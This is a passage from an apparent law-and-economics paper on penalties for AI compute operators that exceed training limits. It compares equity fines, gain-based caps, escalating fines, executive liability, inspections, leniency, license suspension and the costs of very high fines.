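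Shareholders, including managers who own stock, bear the whole loss from a fine. Coffee (2021) argues that this is fairer than it used to be, because large investment institutions now own much of the stock market and can pressure a company's managers. He also says that cash fines today seem mainly to raise stock prices, as happened with Facebook in 2019.

Equity fines also have limits. The company's value may drop when the violation becomes public, so the fund may need many more shares to receive $2 billion. If B's value fell to $4 billion, the fund would have to own half of it. A private company's shares have no market price, and the shares of a single-site company that owes more than it owns may be worthless. A government that kept the shares would profit from the operator's next violation, so the fund should have to sell them by a fixed date. Even taking the entire company would not cover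 a $1 trillion harm.

### Caps tied to the gain

A cap set as a multiple of the gain, like the EU's for insider trading, has the same break-even probability whether a run is worth $200 million or $1.5 billion. None of the caps in the tables above has this property. US criminal law already lets courts fine an offender up to twice the gain or the loss, and a fine of twice the gain deters a violation if p is above 50 percent.

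Admati and colleagues give another reason to base fines on the company's gain. In their model, a company that profits from misconduct despite the fines can respond to a harm-based fine in ways that cause more harm than it would under a profit-based fine. The model is simplified and assumes that enforcement is too weak, but the state AI laws and a $1 million daily rate fit that assumption.

The regulator still has to prove the gain, and the operator holds most of the evidence. The law could presume that the gain was at least the rental value of the computing used, and let the regulator prove a larger one. For the 90-day run, the presumed gain would be $432 million and the cap about $1.7 billion. The break-even probability would be 29 percent if the true gain was $500 million, but 87 percent if it was $1.5 billion and the regulator could not prove it. Legislators should therefore set the maximum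 penalty at the highest of the gain-based cap, a turnover cap and a large fixed sum.

### Doubling the fine for repeat violations

Raising the fine for each repeat violation treats the fine as a sanction and corrects a first fine that was too small. Suppose Operator A faces a first fine of $1.5 billion that doubles with each repeat violation, and p is 25 percent. The expected penalty for each run is $375 million, so A goes ahead. After the regulator catches A, the expected penalty for the next run rises to $750 million, and A stops.

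But A will have made four such runs, on average, before the first fine. They bring in $2 billion, so A is still $500 million ahead after paying. Doubling can end a pattern of violations, but it does little to deter the first few, and a single run may be enough to cause a disaster. Doubling also requires the law to count violations further back than the NRC's two years.

### Personal penalties for executives

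Fines on a company may not affect the people who decided to break the rule. A manager who approves a hidden training run may receive a bonus for the new model and leave before the regulator finds out. Penalties on executives are meant to solve this problem, but Admati and colleagues show how a company can undo them.

Suppose an executive owns 0.2 percent of Operator A. A hidden run worth $500 million to the company is worth $1 million to her. If she faces a personal fine of $5 million and a 25 percent chance of detection, she expects to lose $1.25 million, so she rejects the run. If the board raises her stake to 0.3 percent, the run is worth $1.5 million to her, and she approves it. The larger stake costs the other shareholders only a tenth of a percent of the company, and they can recover some of that by paying her a smaller salary. The board doesn't have to mention the run. Admati and colleagues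 add that companies commonly promise to cover executives' penalties or buy insurance for them.

Research on tax evasion has found that fines on managers generally deter better than fines on the company. A compute law could strengthen fines on managers by forbidding companies to reimburse or insure them. Companies could still offset the fines with larger share awards, which are harder to forbid because they also have legitimate uses. It is harder to offset a ban from managing a licensed operator, or a prison sentence, with money. The FRONTIER Act sets a maximum sentence of ten years for willfully breaking an emergency order.

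Regulators also have to identify the right person. In a large company, many people approve part of a training run, and none may know that the total exceeds the limit. Requiring one named executive to certify each large run would solve this, but a junior manager could become the scapegoat unless the law specifies the executive's rank. Coffee's 1981 article argues for pursuing the company and the individuals together, since the same evidence serves both cases and each defendant has a reason to testify against the other. The US Justice Department adopted a related rule in 2015, giving companies credit for cooperation only if they disclosed everyone involved in the misconduct.

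### More inspections

A higher chance of detection makes the existing caps useful. In the earlier example, tips, meters and audits together give a p of 58 percent. At that level, even a fine of 3 percent of turnover would be enough to deter A. Deterring B also becomes possible, because p is above 50 percent.

More inspection requires staff. J.B. Branch of the consumer group Public Citizen said of the June draft of the federal AI bill that without federal workers to enforce it, "it's just words on paper", according to the Washington Examiner. Patrick Hedger of the trade association NetChoice objected that the draft's audits and data sharing could expose companies' trade secrets. The risk is real because stolen designs could be worth more to a competitor than any fine is to the Treasury. Letting inspectors examine sensitive records only at the operator's site would reduce it.

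Regulators can also offer leniency to companies that report themselves, but generous terms can backfire. Admati and colleagues find that deep discounts make misconduct more profitable, so a company may do more of it before confessing, and the total harm may rise even though the violation ends sooner. They describe a recent policy of federal prosecutors in Manhattan that lets a company avoid prosecution, fines and forfeiture if it reports its own fraud and makes reasonable efforts to compensate the victims. If a compute regulator copied this policy, an operator that confessed to a hidden run would usually have no victims to compensate and could keep the $500 million.

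### When to act on the license

If an operator keeps breaking its limit after a fine, or can't pay, the regulator needs a measure that does not depend on the operator's wealth. Suspending the license stops the conduct and can be expensive even for a company with little revenue. Operator B earns only about $274,000 a day, but its equipment would lose about $5.5 million in value each day it sat idle. A 91-day suspension would cost it roughly the $500 million it gained.

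A regulator may hesitate to close a cloud company on which thousands of customers depend, and the company will know this. A threat to suspend only large training jobs is more credible, since the operator could keep serving customers with the same chips. The law could also make this suspension automatic after a second willful violation or when a final fine goes unpaid. The operator could still ask a court to lift the suspension, but it could not count on the regulator's reluctance to impose it.

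Some scholars would go further and replace fines with supervision. A post on Compliance & Enforcement, a blog hosted by New York University, argues that corporate fines don't influence companies as people had hoped, and proposes replacing them with orders to reform. Prosecutors already require reforms in some settlements, though imperfectly. Coffee's 2022 article blames those settlements, together with very generous credit for compliance plans that had already failed, for the weakness of corporate criminal law in the United States. The disagreement is partly about whether outsiders can tell if a company has really reformed. For compute, they often can, because a regulator can check whether an operator has installed the meters and let the auditors in.

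### The case against very high fines

Fines of several billion dollars may make honest companies too cautious. Landes warns that large fines combined with legal errors can deter useful business. Suppose an operator wants to train a model with 95 percent of the computing it is allowed, and thinks there is a 2 percent chance that the regulator will miscount and fine it $5 billion. The expected loss is $100 million. If a run at 80 percent of the limit carries no such risk, the operator will choose it unless the larger model is worth at least $100 million more. Society then loses the better model and, if the limit was set correctly, gains no safety. An agreed counting method and the right to a ruling before the run starts would prevent most of this loss, except where the duty is vague, such as "adequate" security.

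Larger fines also make concealment more valuable. Disguising the run in the earlier example cuts the probability of detection from 40 to 10 percent, which saves the operator 30 percent of the fine on average. That is $450 million on a $1.5 billion fine and $1.5 billion on a $5 billion fine. Operators may also stop recording near misses, or send every internal review through their lawyers to keep it confidential, which deprives the regulator of information it needs to prevent accidents. A separate, heavier fine for concealment and lenient treatment of honest accident reports both weaken this objection.

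High fines may also discourage investment. If an operator with a $10 billion site faces a 1 percent chance each year of a wrongful $5 billion fine, the expected cost is $50 million a year, which lowers its annual return by half a percentage point. Lenders would charge higher interest, because a fine of that size could bankrupt the operator. Amazon could absorb this easily, but a specialist cloud company with thin profits might not, so very high fines could limit the industry to the few companies that can afford the risk. Operators might also build in countries with weaker rules. The amount of investment that would be lost is unknown. The largest companies have kept building even though Europe can fine them up to a set percentage of turnover, but European regulators have seldom charged close to the maximum. Reducing the chance of a wrongful fine is a more reliable way to lower this cost than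 reducing the fine, because a smaller fine also lowers the expected penalty for operators that break the rules.
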